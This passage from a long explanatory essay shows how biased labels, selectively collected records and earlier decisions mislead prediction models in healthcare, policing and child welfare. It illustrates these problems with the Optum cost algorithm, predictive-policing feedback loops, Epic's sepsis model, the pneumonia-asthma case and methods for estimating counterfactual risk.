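Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let $Y$ be the true outcome and $Y'$ the proxy. The smaller model uses features $X$, and the larger one also uses $Z$. Both give the best possible predictions of the proxy, which are $\hat{Y}_{X}$ and $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$. Then

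$$E\bigl[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}-Y)^2\bigr]-E\bigl[(\hat{Y}_{X}-Y)^2\bigr] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X)]-E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X,Z)]-2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},Y\mid X)]$$

The left side is how much worse the larger model is at predicting the true outcome. The two variance terms give how much $Z$ improves predictions of the proxy, an amount that is never negative. The covariance shows whether, among people with the same $X$, the larger model gives higher predictions to those whose true outcome is higher. In the example, both patients have the same need, so the covariance is zero and the larger model is worse by 2.25 − 0 − 0 = 2.25.

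An extra feature therefore helps only if twice the covariance exceeds the improvement on the proxy. The better a feature predicts the proxy, the better it must also predict the truth to be worth including. If the label's only error is independent and random, more information generally helps, as the usual advice holds.

Their first illustration uses arrests as a proxy for crime, but they also tested the idea on the synthetic version of the hospital's records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 features and the other on only the 128 that described current health, which excluded past costs and demographic details. Then they counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

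Dropping features does not fix the label. In the two-patient example, a cut-off of 9 would exclude both patients under the smaller model, although each has a need of 10. Choosing which features to drop is also hard, because the covariance depends on the true outcome, and a hospital that had the true outcome for everyone could train on it instead. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group, or simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions.

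### When cost is the right target

The paper does not name the manufacturer, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identifies it as Optum. According to the news story *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This reply is true, but it also describes an error of the third kind if the hospital wanted to know who was sickest.

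Some organizations do want to predict cost. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) lists setting prices, holding reserves and risk adjustment as proper uses of predicted spending, but warns that it may be the wrong basis for deciding who would benefit from extra care. Risk adjustment means paying insurers more for members who are likely to cost more, so that insurers can afford to cover sick people. In the United States, it helps determine the more than $450 billion a year paid to Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within the public insurance scheme for older people. But payments based on past spending may help keep spending low for groups that have had too little care. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) presents two algorithms meant to make these payments fairer to minority populations.

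Obermeyer and colleagues also accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since care programmes exist partly to save money. But the programmes mainly prevent medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home rises. A hospital concerned only with its budget would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs, and in the experiment that label raised the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

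The study had some effect on the industry. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, telling it to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it (Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). In 2020 another vendor, Milliman, tested its own risk models using the study's definition of racial bias. The 84 per cent improvement came from an experiment on Optum's data, and Obermeyer and colleagues described putting it into the product as a goal.

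More recent efforts have focused on the health systems that buy these algorithms. In April 2025 the Digital Medicine Society released a free toolkit, based partly on work in New York, for health systems that want to remove biased algorithms. It includes ways to find and support affected patients and to track whether care becomes more equal. The toolkit suggests that health systems want to change, but it doesn't show how many have stopped ranking patients by cost.

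### Finding a better label

In a story kept by the AI Incident Database, Obermeyer told a reporter that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, and that the hard part is choosing that variable.

Sometimes there is no obvious choice of target. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for predicting homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the label was whether a person used homelessness services. That label misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The researchers could not observe those people directly, but they knew that most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter. They therefore defined the label over twelve months, so that it always included a winter. The same method would work less well in a warm place, where many homeless people never go to a shelter.

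A system can also combine several labels, but somebody must then decide how much each one counts. Suppose a hospital ranks patients by $wC+(1-w)N$, where $C$ is cost, $N$ is need and $w$ is the weight on cost. A patient with a need of 10 and a cost of 7 scores $10-3w$. A less sick patient with full access to care, whose need and cost are both 8, scores 8 whatever the weight. The sicker patient comes first only if $w$ is below two thirds. The hospital cannot learn from data which side of two thirds to choose, since that depends on how much it cares about money compared with illness.

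Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured how much such weights matter, again using the released hospital data. They combined predictions of total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and found that the weights that put the most Black patients in the top 3 per cent were 5 per cent on total costs, zero on avoidable costs and 95 per cent on chronic conditions. A hospital with a different goal for who should be selected would choose different weights. By the paper's measure, changing the weights could alter the selection of nearly 5 per cent of patients, compared with only about 1 to 2 per cent for switching between models that fitted a single target almost equally well.

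When the programme took the top 10 per cent, more than half of the patients selected were the same under every set of weights. A hospital could admit those patients to the programme with some confidence and spend its time discussing the rest.

The more direct label can also mislead, because a chronic condition usually enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Patients who rarely see a doctor may therefore look healthier than they are. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, examined this using UK Biobank, a British research project that tested every participant's blood whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Among 186,449 people, 19 per cent of those with blood sugar in the diabetes range had no record of the disease. The figure was 32 per cent for reduced kidney function and 62 per cent for anaemia. Some of these missing diagnoses may be reasonable,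 since a doctor can decide that a borderline result needs no diagnosis, and a single test does not prove disease.

Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on the blood tests. The difference was especially large for diabetes in non-white participants, where the model trained on diagnoses found 32 per cent of the unrecorded cases and the model trained on blood tests found 89 per cent. But the model trained on blood tests selected 74 per cent of this group for testing, and only about 3 per cent of those selected had a result in the diabetes range.

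The bias sometimes ran opposite to the expected direction. Doctors had recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants and in those from the poorest areas, even after Jeong and colleagues allowed for its severity. A hospital could not have corrected its labels simply by assuming that disadvantaged groups are always underdiagnosed.

Later diagnoses do not necessarily show which model is best. Jeong and colleagues compared anaemia models trained on four kinds of label. The one that best predicted who would later receive a diagnosis was the worst at identifying who already had low haemoglobin.

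## How data collection can point to the wrong cause

Jeong and colleagues could see what doctors had missed because UK Biobank tested every participant's blood. Most organizations have only the records their staff made at work. A police database lists crimes officers saw or somebody reported, and a hospital file contains the tests a doctor thought worth ordering. These records reflect what the institution's staff did as well as the people it deals with, so anyone who reads them as a plain account of crime or illness may blame the wrong cause.

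### Where the police look

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use. They built a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics, and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area used drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across the city. But areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

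They then ran the police data through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. The algorithm assumes that a crime makes more crimes nearby likelier, much as an earthquake does with aftershocks, and flags the places with the highest predicted rates for extra policing the next day. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. If Oakland had followed it in 2011, Black residents would have experienced this extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly the same for both groups.

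The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac's study used no actual PredPol predictions, and that the company did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that drug crime was useful to study because police data on it can be compared with surveys. To the objection that people do not always use drugs where they live, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession. This is a reasonable defence, though street dealing could still be more concentrated than drug use. Patrols also may not explain the whole difference between the police data and the surveys. Lum and Isaac accept that residents' willingness to call the police varies too, and that for many crimes this may be the larger source of bias.

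The records can also keep an error going. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but for historical reasons six of the city's ten patrols work in district A and four in district B. Each patrol finds 10 crimes a month, so the records show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. If the police assign next month's patrols in proportion to recorded crime, A gets six again, and the records again show 60 and 40. After ten years, the police have 12,000 recorded crimes, which seem to confirm that A has 50% more crime than B. If they instead move one patrol a month to the district with more recorded crime, A has all ten by the fifth month, and B appears to have no crime.

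*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to model how chance affects where police are sent. Red balls stand for one district and black balls for the other. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the city's only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. When the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting number of each colour. With six red balls and four black, the share averages 60 per cent and usually ends up between about 45 and 75. With 600 and 400, it usually ends up within 3 points of 60. A longer biased history therefore makes the error harder to escape, even though more data normally helps.

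Even a small difference in crime rates can make the error keep growing. In the urn model, if a visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B, the officer eventually goes only to B. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, using estimated drug use as the true crime rate. The busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of the police, but its share moved towards 100 per cent.

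Crimes that residents report weaken this effect, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Let $\lambda^*$ be A's true share of crime, and let $\kappa$ be the total weight of reported crime divided by the weighted difference between the rates at which officers discover crime in B and in A. The long-run share of patrols that A receives is then

$$x^*=m-\sqrt{m^2-\kappa\lambda^*},\qquad m=\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa+1)$$

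If the crime rates are 10 and 11 per cent and reports and discoveries have equal weight, $\kappa$ is 0.21/0.01, or 21, so $m$ is 11. The value of $\lambda^*$ is 10/21, or 47.6 per cent, and the formula gives A 46.4 per cent of the patrols. Reports therefore reduce the distortion in this example to about one percentage point, although, as Ensign and colleagues emphasize, they do not remove it.

That result depends on residents of both districts reporting the same proportion of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's victim reporting rate. The models in that work predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported at lower rates, regardless of how much crime there was.

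Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If A gets 60 per cent of the patrols, the police drop 60 per cent of the crimes they find there and 40 per cent of those they find in B. In the example with ten patrols, this leaves 24 crimes in each district, which correctly shows that the districts are equal. But the police need to know where the patrols went, which a list of crimes does not record. The correction may also fail if officers find crime more easily in one district than in the other.

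The results of a trial in Los Angeles were less alarming. Officers received maps of 20 target areas each day, drawn by an algorithm on some randomly chosen days and by a police analyst on the others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found that the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. The algorithm used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which victims mostly report themselves. The Markup describes the study as the work of PredPol's founders.

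The trial shows that arrests were no more unequal under the algorithm's maps than under the analysts' maps. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether the algorithm and the analysts were both biased. The two kinds of map presumably drew on the same growing crime records, so a gradual distortion in those records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues also say that pessimism may be warranted if such a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion over.

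Semsar and colleagues found that the older practice of sending officers to past hotspots produces feedback too. In their simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, predictive policing was on average fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, but its bias grew faster. In some runs, the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods.

### What a test order reveals

In a hospital, the decision to record something is itself informative. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient, whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes*, 2018) studied 272 common types of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They found that the timing of a test often predicted survival better than its result.

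According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospital staff usually take samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A sample taken at another time suggests that the patient has acute symptoms.

A model can use this information if the hospital only wants to predict who is likely to die, but the information can mislead people who treat it as evidence about biology. The same review describes researchers who noticed that blood sugar in critically ill patients varied over 24 hours and attributed this to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the pattern arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients. A doctor who timed insulin to suit the supposed body clock would have been responding partly to the testing schedule.

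Researchers sometimes try to avoid gaps in the data by using only patients with plenty of results, but the resulting sample includes too many sick people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Severely ill patients, those in class 4 of a standard scale of health before surgery, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

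### A sepsis warning that came too late

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

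The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a chosen time and checked how well it separated patients with sepsis from the rest. They then repeated the check with earlier cutoff times. The last row of the table uses only scores up to the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They treated such an order as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

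| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians appeared to suspect it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last evaluation, the model did no better than chance. In about 85 per cent of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these treatments or tests before the patient met the formal definition. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already ordered them. If the hospital's real problem was a delay between ordering antibiotics and giving them, alerting doctors to sepsis they already suspected would not have helped.

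Only part of the drop is evidence that the model copied doctors. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second test and the third, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop might therefore have happened anyway, because predicting earlier, from less data, is harder. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

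The usual sepsis label also marks onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met a standard definition of sepsis. A model that detected the labelled onset exactly when it occurred would therefore be, on average, seven hours late by their judgement.

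Epic has since released a second version, which seems to avoid much of the problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study at four health systems, reports AUCs of 0.82–0.92. The range fell only to 0.80–0.90 when the researchers judged the model against signs of clinicians' suspicion. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the site.

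How useful those hours are depends partly on how many false alarms come with them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted each prediction separately. The first method gives the model credit for one high score at any point in the stay. The second is closer to the situation of a nurse who has to decide what to do about a single score.

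### What the X-ray grades left out

Records can be complete and still omit the cause. Doctors commonly judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis from a radiologist's grade of an X-ray. In the United States, Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This seems to suggest that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents a study by Pierson and colleagues as an unusual attempt to use an algorithm to remedy unequal care. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how much pain each patient reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. As *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes, they trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and kept another 1,295 people for the final test. They then asked how much of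 the racial gap in pain remained among patients with equally severe disease. In a simplified form, this means fitting

$$\text{pain}_i=a+b\,\text{severity}_i+d\,\text{group}_i+e_i$$

where $d$ is the remaining gap. If the gap is 10 points before allowing for severity and $d$ is 9.1, severity accounts for 9 per cent of it. That was the proportion for the radiologists' grades. The network's scores accounted for 43 per cent, as if $d$ had fallen to 5.7. The exact improvement is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from about 3 to 12 times as much as the grades explained. Results for patients with lower incomes and less education were similar.

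The grades had therefore made some of the pain seem to come from outside the knee, although the X-rays contained signs of it. This matters for treatment because doctors consider severity when deciding whom to offer a knee replacement. A network trained to copy the grades would have learned to leave out the same signs.

Not every unexplained difference has a hidden cause of this kind. More than half of the gap remained even with the network's scores, and some of it may come from outside the knee. For instance, *Ethnic differences in pain, function, and catastrophizing in South Florida adults* (Quintero, Jahn and colleagues, 2025) compared Hispanic and non-Hispanic white patients on both pain and pain catastrophizing, the tendency to dwell on pain and expect the worst.

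A gap can also remain when researchers have identified the only cause but measure it imprecisely. Suppose knee damage completely explains pain, and one group scores 10 points higher on both. If 30 per cent of the variation in measured damage within each group is random error, the regression will estimate only 0.7 points of pain per measured point of damage. Damage will then appear to explain only 7 points of the gap in pain, leaving 3 unexplained even though there is no other cause.

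A model can explain more of a gap without having found its cause. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, warn that algorithms have inferred patients' race without being trained to do so. A network that could tell race from an X-ray might shrink the gap by giving Black patients higher scores, without detecting any source of pain. The knee researchers found that their network's success depended on training it on a diverse set of patients. That fits their explanation, since the network needs examples of the kinds of damage that different patients have, but it would also fit a network that had learned to recognize race. A better test is whether the scores predict pain among patients of the same race.

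### Why test data do not reveal the fault

As in the hiring example, testing a model on cases kept out of training cannot reveal an error that those cases share. Suppose police in two cities each record 60 crimes a month in district A and 40 in district B. In the first city, the districts have equal crime, but six of the ten patrols work in A. In the second, each district has five patrols, and a patrol finds 12 crimes in A and 8 in B because A has more crime. A model that predicts 60 and 40 for next month will get a perfect score in both cities, but its prediction reflects a real difference in crime only in the second. Because the crime records are identical, no calculation on them can show which city they came from, even if analysts set aside more months for testing.

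The number of patrols in each district would settle the matter at once. If an organization has no such records, it may have to collect some cases differently. *Bias and Fairness*, by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, gives the example of a model that predicts health violations at restaurants from inspections that followed complaints. It suggests a trial of randomized inspections to get more representative data. A police force could similarly send a few patrols to randomly chosen districts and analyse their findings separately.

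Sometimes analysts can measure how much a model depends on the way staff collected the data. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study of cancer patients at a university hospital, acknowledges that doctors often order tests because they suspect a problem, and it includes control analyses of how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions. These analyses are less direct than testing patients at random, but they require no extra blood samples.

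### Neglected data work

All of these checks require someone to find out how the data was produced, and AI teams tend to value that work less than building models. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people working on AI in fields such as health and conservation, in India, several African countries and elsewhere. They describe data as the most undervalued part of AI, and call it a "data cascade" when an early problem with data goes unnoticed and causes growing trouble later.

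Such problems are easier to miss when organizations divide the work among different people. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* notes that data work can involve collectors, annotators and developers, often in several teams. The person who trains a model may therefore never meet anyone who knows why a particular test or patrol took place. At CarCorp, a data scientist mistook high incomes among people with poor credit for errors, and he would have "corrected" them if managers who knew the business had not stopped him.

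Better documentation could pass on some of this knowledge. Alderman and colleagues drew up 29 recommendations for documenting and using health data, with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. They want dataset maintainers to describe a dataset's limitations openly, and users to ask how it might disadvantage particular groups. They also caution that data recorded without error would still reflect social inequalities. A note explaining that an antibiotic order usually means a doctor already suspects infection would help anyone building a sepsis model, but the developers would still have to decide whether to predict sepsis or the doctor's suspicion of it.

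## How past decisions distort the outcomes a model learns from

A complete and accurate record can still mislead if an earlier decision changed the outcome it describes. The coached employee who sold 60 units instead of 40 was an example of this decision dependency. It arises wherever an institution tries to prevent an outcome that it later records.

### Two kinds of risk

When someone calls a child welfare hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. Suppose a county has records of 100 very similar referrals. It investigated 80 of the families, and 8 of them (10 per cent) were reported again within six months. It did not investigate the other 20, and 10 of them (50 per cent) were reported again in the same period. A model trained on these records will estimate the next similar family's risk of a new report at 18 per cent, because 18 of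 the 100 families were reported again.

Let $X$ be the recorded facts about a case, let $T$ be 1 if the county investigated and 0 if it did not, and let $Y$ be 1 if there was a new report. The usual target of a prediction model is $E[Y\mid X]$, the average recorded outcome among cases with the same facts. That average mixes the results of two decisions:

$$E[Y\mid X]=\Pr(T{=}1\mid X)\,E[Y\mid X,T{=}1]+\Pr(T{=}0\mid X)\,E[Y\mid X,T{=}0]=0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.5=0.18$$

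A worker looking for the families in most danger, rather than those an investigation would help most, needs to know what will happen if nobody investigates. That is $E[Y(0)\mid X]$, which is 50 per cent if the two groups of families were comparable. The recorded average of 18 per cent depends on how often the county investigated as well as on the families themselves. If the county had investigated only 20 of the same 100 families, the average would have been 42 per cent.

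The error can also make the model rank families in the wrong order. Suppose that in a second type of family, 25 per cent have a new report whether or not anyone investigates. The model ranks this type above the first because it predicts a risk of 25 per cent for the second type and 18 per cent for the first. Without an investigation, however, the first type has twice the risk of the second. A county that followed the ranking would stop investigating the families for whom investigations had worked.

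### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known case is a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight.

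Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of the prediction, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

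The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they could not inspect the neural networks for similar problems that nobody had thought of, so they decided against using them on patients. They chose logistic regression, which had picked up the same pattern but let them correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they did not confirm it.

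They suggest deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it. Either change would stop the model from treating asthma as protective, but neither measures how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthma patient at home. Deleting the term assumes that asthma makes no difference, and redrawing it relies on the expert's opinion. A conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthma patients may also reach care sooner than others. If so, part of their advantage arose before the hospital made any decision, and a good estimate of their risk without intensive care should include that part.

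In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know $E[Y\mid X]$, the expected outcome for patients with features $X$ under the care they usually get. The question "How risky is this patient?" therefore needs to specify a treatment. Without one, it is incomplete, like Hand's question about which car is more efficient.

### Three ways to estimate risk without intervention

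Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a study of whether language models notice decision dependency, accept three procedures for estimating $E[Y(0)\mid X]$. The simplest is to train only on untreated cases:

$$E[Y(0)\mid X]=E[Y\mid X,T=0]$$

In the hotline example, analysts would set aside the 80 investigated families and find that 10 of the remaining 20 had a new report. This gives the right answer of 50 per cent but discards most of the data.

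Analysts can instead train one model on everyone, with the decision as a predictor, and set the decision to zero whenever they make a prediction. If $m(x,t)$ is the average outcome for cases with facts $x$ and decision $t$, then

$$E[Y(0)\mid X]=m(X,0)$$

Setting the decision to zero is essential, because otherwise the model would predict 10 per cent for any family marked as investigated. The model must also allow the effect of an investigation to vary between families. Suppose the hotline example has 100 families of each type, and the county investigated 80 of each. Investigations lower the risk by 40 percentage points for the first type and not at all for the second. A linear model that assumes the same effect for every family will estimate that effect as 20 points. It will then estimate the risk without investigation as 34 per cent for the first type and 41 per cent for the second, when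 the true figures are 50 and 25 per cent.

Inverse-propensity weighting counts each untreated case more heavily the rarer such cases are. With $p_0(X)=\Pr(T=0\mid X)$,

$$E[Y(0)\mid X]=E[wY\mid X],\qquad w=\frac{1\{T=0\}}{p_0(X)}$$

where $1\{T=0\}$ is 1 for untreated cases and 0 for the rest. One in five of the original families went without an investigation, so each of those counts as five. The 10 new reports become 50 out of 100.

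Weights are especially useful for averages over different kinds of family. Suppose the county also has 100 milder referrals. It left 80 of them alone and received new reports about 4 of those. Among all the families it left alone, 14 of 100 had a new report, but 80 of those 100 families were milder cases. With weights of 5 for the more serious cases and 1.25 for the milder ones, the 14 reports become 55 out of 200, or 27.5 per cent, which is the average risk if the county investigated nobody.

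### When the assumptions fail

All three procedures require ignorability, which means that among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision is unrelated to what would happen without intervention ($Y(0)\perp T\mid X$). They also require overlap, which means that $p_0(X)>0$ for every kind of case that needs a prediction. Finally, a decision about one family must not affect another family's outcome.

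Ignorability fails if hotline workers act on information missing from the records, such as fear in a caller's voice. If 70 per cent of the investigated families would have had a new report without the investigation, the true risk is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70, or 66 per cent. The three procedures would still estimate the risk at 50 per cent. That is closer than 18 per cent, but no one could tell from the records that it is too low.

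If we assume nothing about the investigated families, their risk without investigation could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, which puts the risk for the whole group between 10 and 90 per cent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to narrow such ranges using weaker assumptions than ignorability. For example, if experienced staff are confident that the investigated families were no safer than the others and at most 10 points riskier, the range for the whole group narrows to 50 to 58 per cent, which is enough to rank the group above families with a risk of 25 per cent.

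Overlap fails if, for example, the county investigates every report of a broken bone. The records then contain no uninvestigated cases of this kind, but software will still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other families. If the county doesn't investigate one such case in a thousand, overlap technically holds, but that single family gets a weight of 1,000.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) suggests leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, since the worker already knows what to do. This is reasonable for a hotline that intends to keep its rules. It would not have helped the pneumonia project if hospitals sent nearly every asthma patient to intensive care, because the project was partly meant to find out whether such patients could safely stay at home.

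### Outcomes seen only after some decisions

Sometimes a decision determines whether an outcome can be recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. The same holds for reoffending before trial. The coeliac team also had this problem, because only patients whose doctors had ordered a test had results.

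De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on such records estimates $P(Y=1\mid X,D=1)$, where $D=1$ means the decision allowed someone to see the outcome. Users may mistake this for $P(Y=1\mid X)$. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical files and releases the 60 who come to court with a supportive family. Of those 60, 6 fail to return. Of the 40 detained, 16 would have failed to return if released. The model gives all 100 a risk of 10 per cent, but 22 would fail to return if the court released everyone.

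A child welfare hotline can have either problem, depending on which outcome the model predicts. A new report can follow any call, but an agency removes a child from home only after an investigation. Coston and colleagues used new reports as their outcome because removals could not show the risk a child would face without an investigation.

Overlap often fails for selective labels because some cases leave the decision-maker little choice. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in the missing outcomes with the experts' judgement. If hotline workers would investigate a certain kind of call less than 5 per cent of the time, the analyst labels those calls as safe. On data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, this did not change overall measured performance, probably because few calls were so clear-cut.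 The method also introduces any prejudice the workers share into the training data, a risk De-Arteaga and colleagues left for later work.

Analysts can also learn about missing outcomes from disagreement between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 while a strict one releases 80. An algorithm can choose 10 more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90. Analysts know how the remaining 80 behaved, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 80. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), researchers who used such differences in leniency found that algorithms could do better than some judges. But analysts still can't tell how the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained would have behaved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with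 Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when the judge may know more than is in the records.

### Testing against outcomes nobody saw

Recorded outcomes are a poor test of a model of $Y(0)$, because they make the model look wrong whenever an intervention worked. Testing only on untreated cases is also misleading if those cases are unusual.

Coston and colleagues recommend a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts with a model's predictions and corrects them using the untreated cases. If $\hat m(X)$ is the predicted risk without intervention and $\hat p_0(X)$ the estimated chance of no intervention, the average risk is

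$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(X_i)+\frac{1-T_i}{\hat p_0(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Suppose the model wrongly predicts 40 per cent for the original 100 families. That implies 8 new reports among the 20 families that the county left alone, but there were 10. The 2 extra reports, each with a weight of 5, add 10 percentage points and bring the estimate to the correct 50 per cent. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the model's errors would have averaged zero, leaving the estimate at 50. The method therefore needs only the model or the weights to be right, although it still depends on ignorability. Similar formulas give the share of high-risk cases that a model identifies and the share of its warnings that are correct.

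They applied this to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. One model predicted new reports in the usual way, and a "counterfactual" model learned only from calls the county had not investigated. The usual model did better when judged by recorded outcomes. The two did equally well on uninvestigated calls, and the counterfactual model did better on the doubly robust estimate.

Nobody could check which verdict was right, so Coston and colleagues looked at children whom the agency later removed from home. If the county had used each model to choose half of the calls to investigate, the counterfactual model would have caught 73 per cent of these cases and the usual model about half. The counterfactual model's AUC for predicting removal was 0.62, and the usual model's was 0.48. This is good evidence that the usual model underestimated the risk in cases where the agency had stepped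 in. However, social workers decide which children to remove, so the test partly measures agreement with them.

Decision dependency can also undermine attempts to make models fair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every boy who attends passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise more false alarms about boys. In simulated data, a model missed 50 per cent of high-risk cases in each of two groups. After a standard correction that equalized error rates on recorded outcomes, it missed 58 per cent in the group that had historically received more help and 64 per cent in the group that had received less.

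### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Once an institution starts using a model, the model's predictions influence the next round of outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can leave patients worse off even while the model's measured performance improves.

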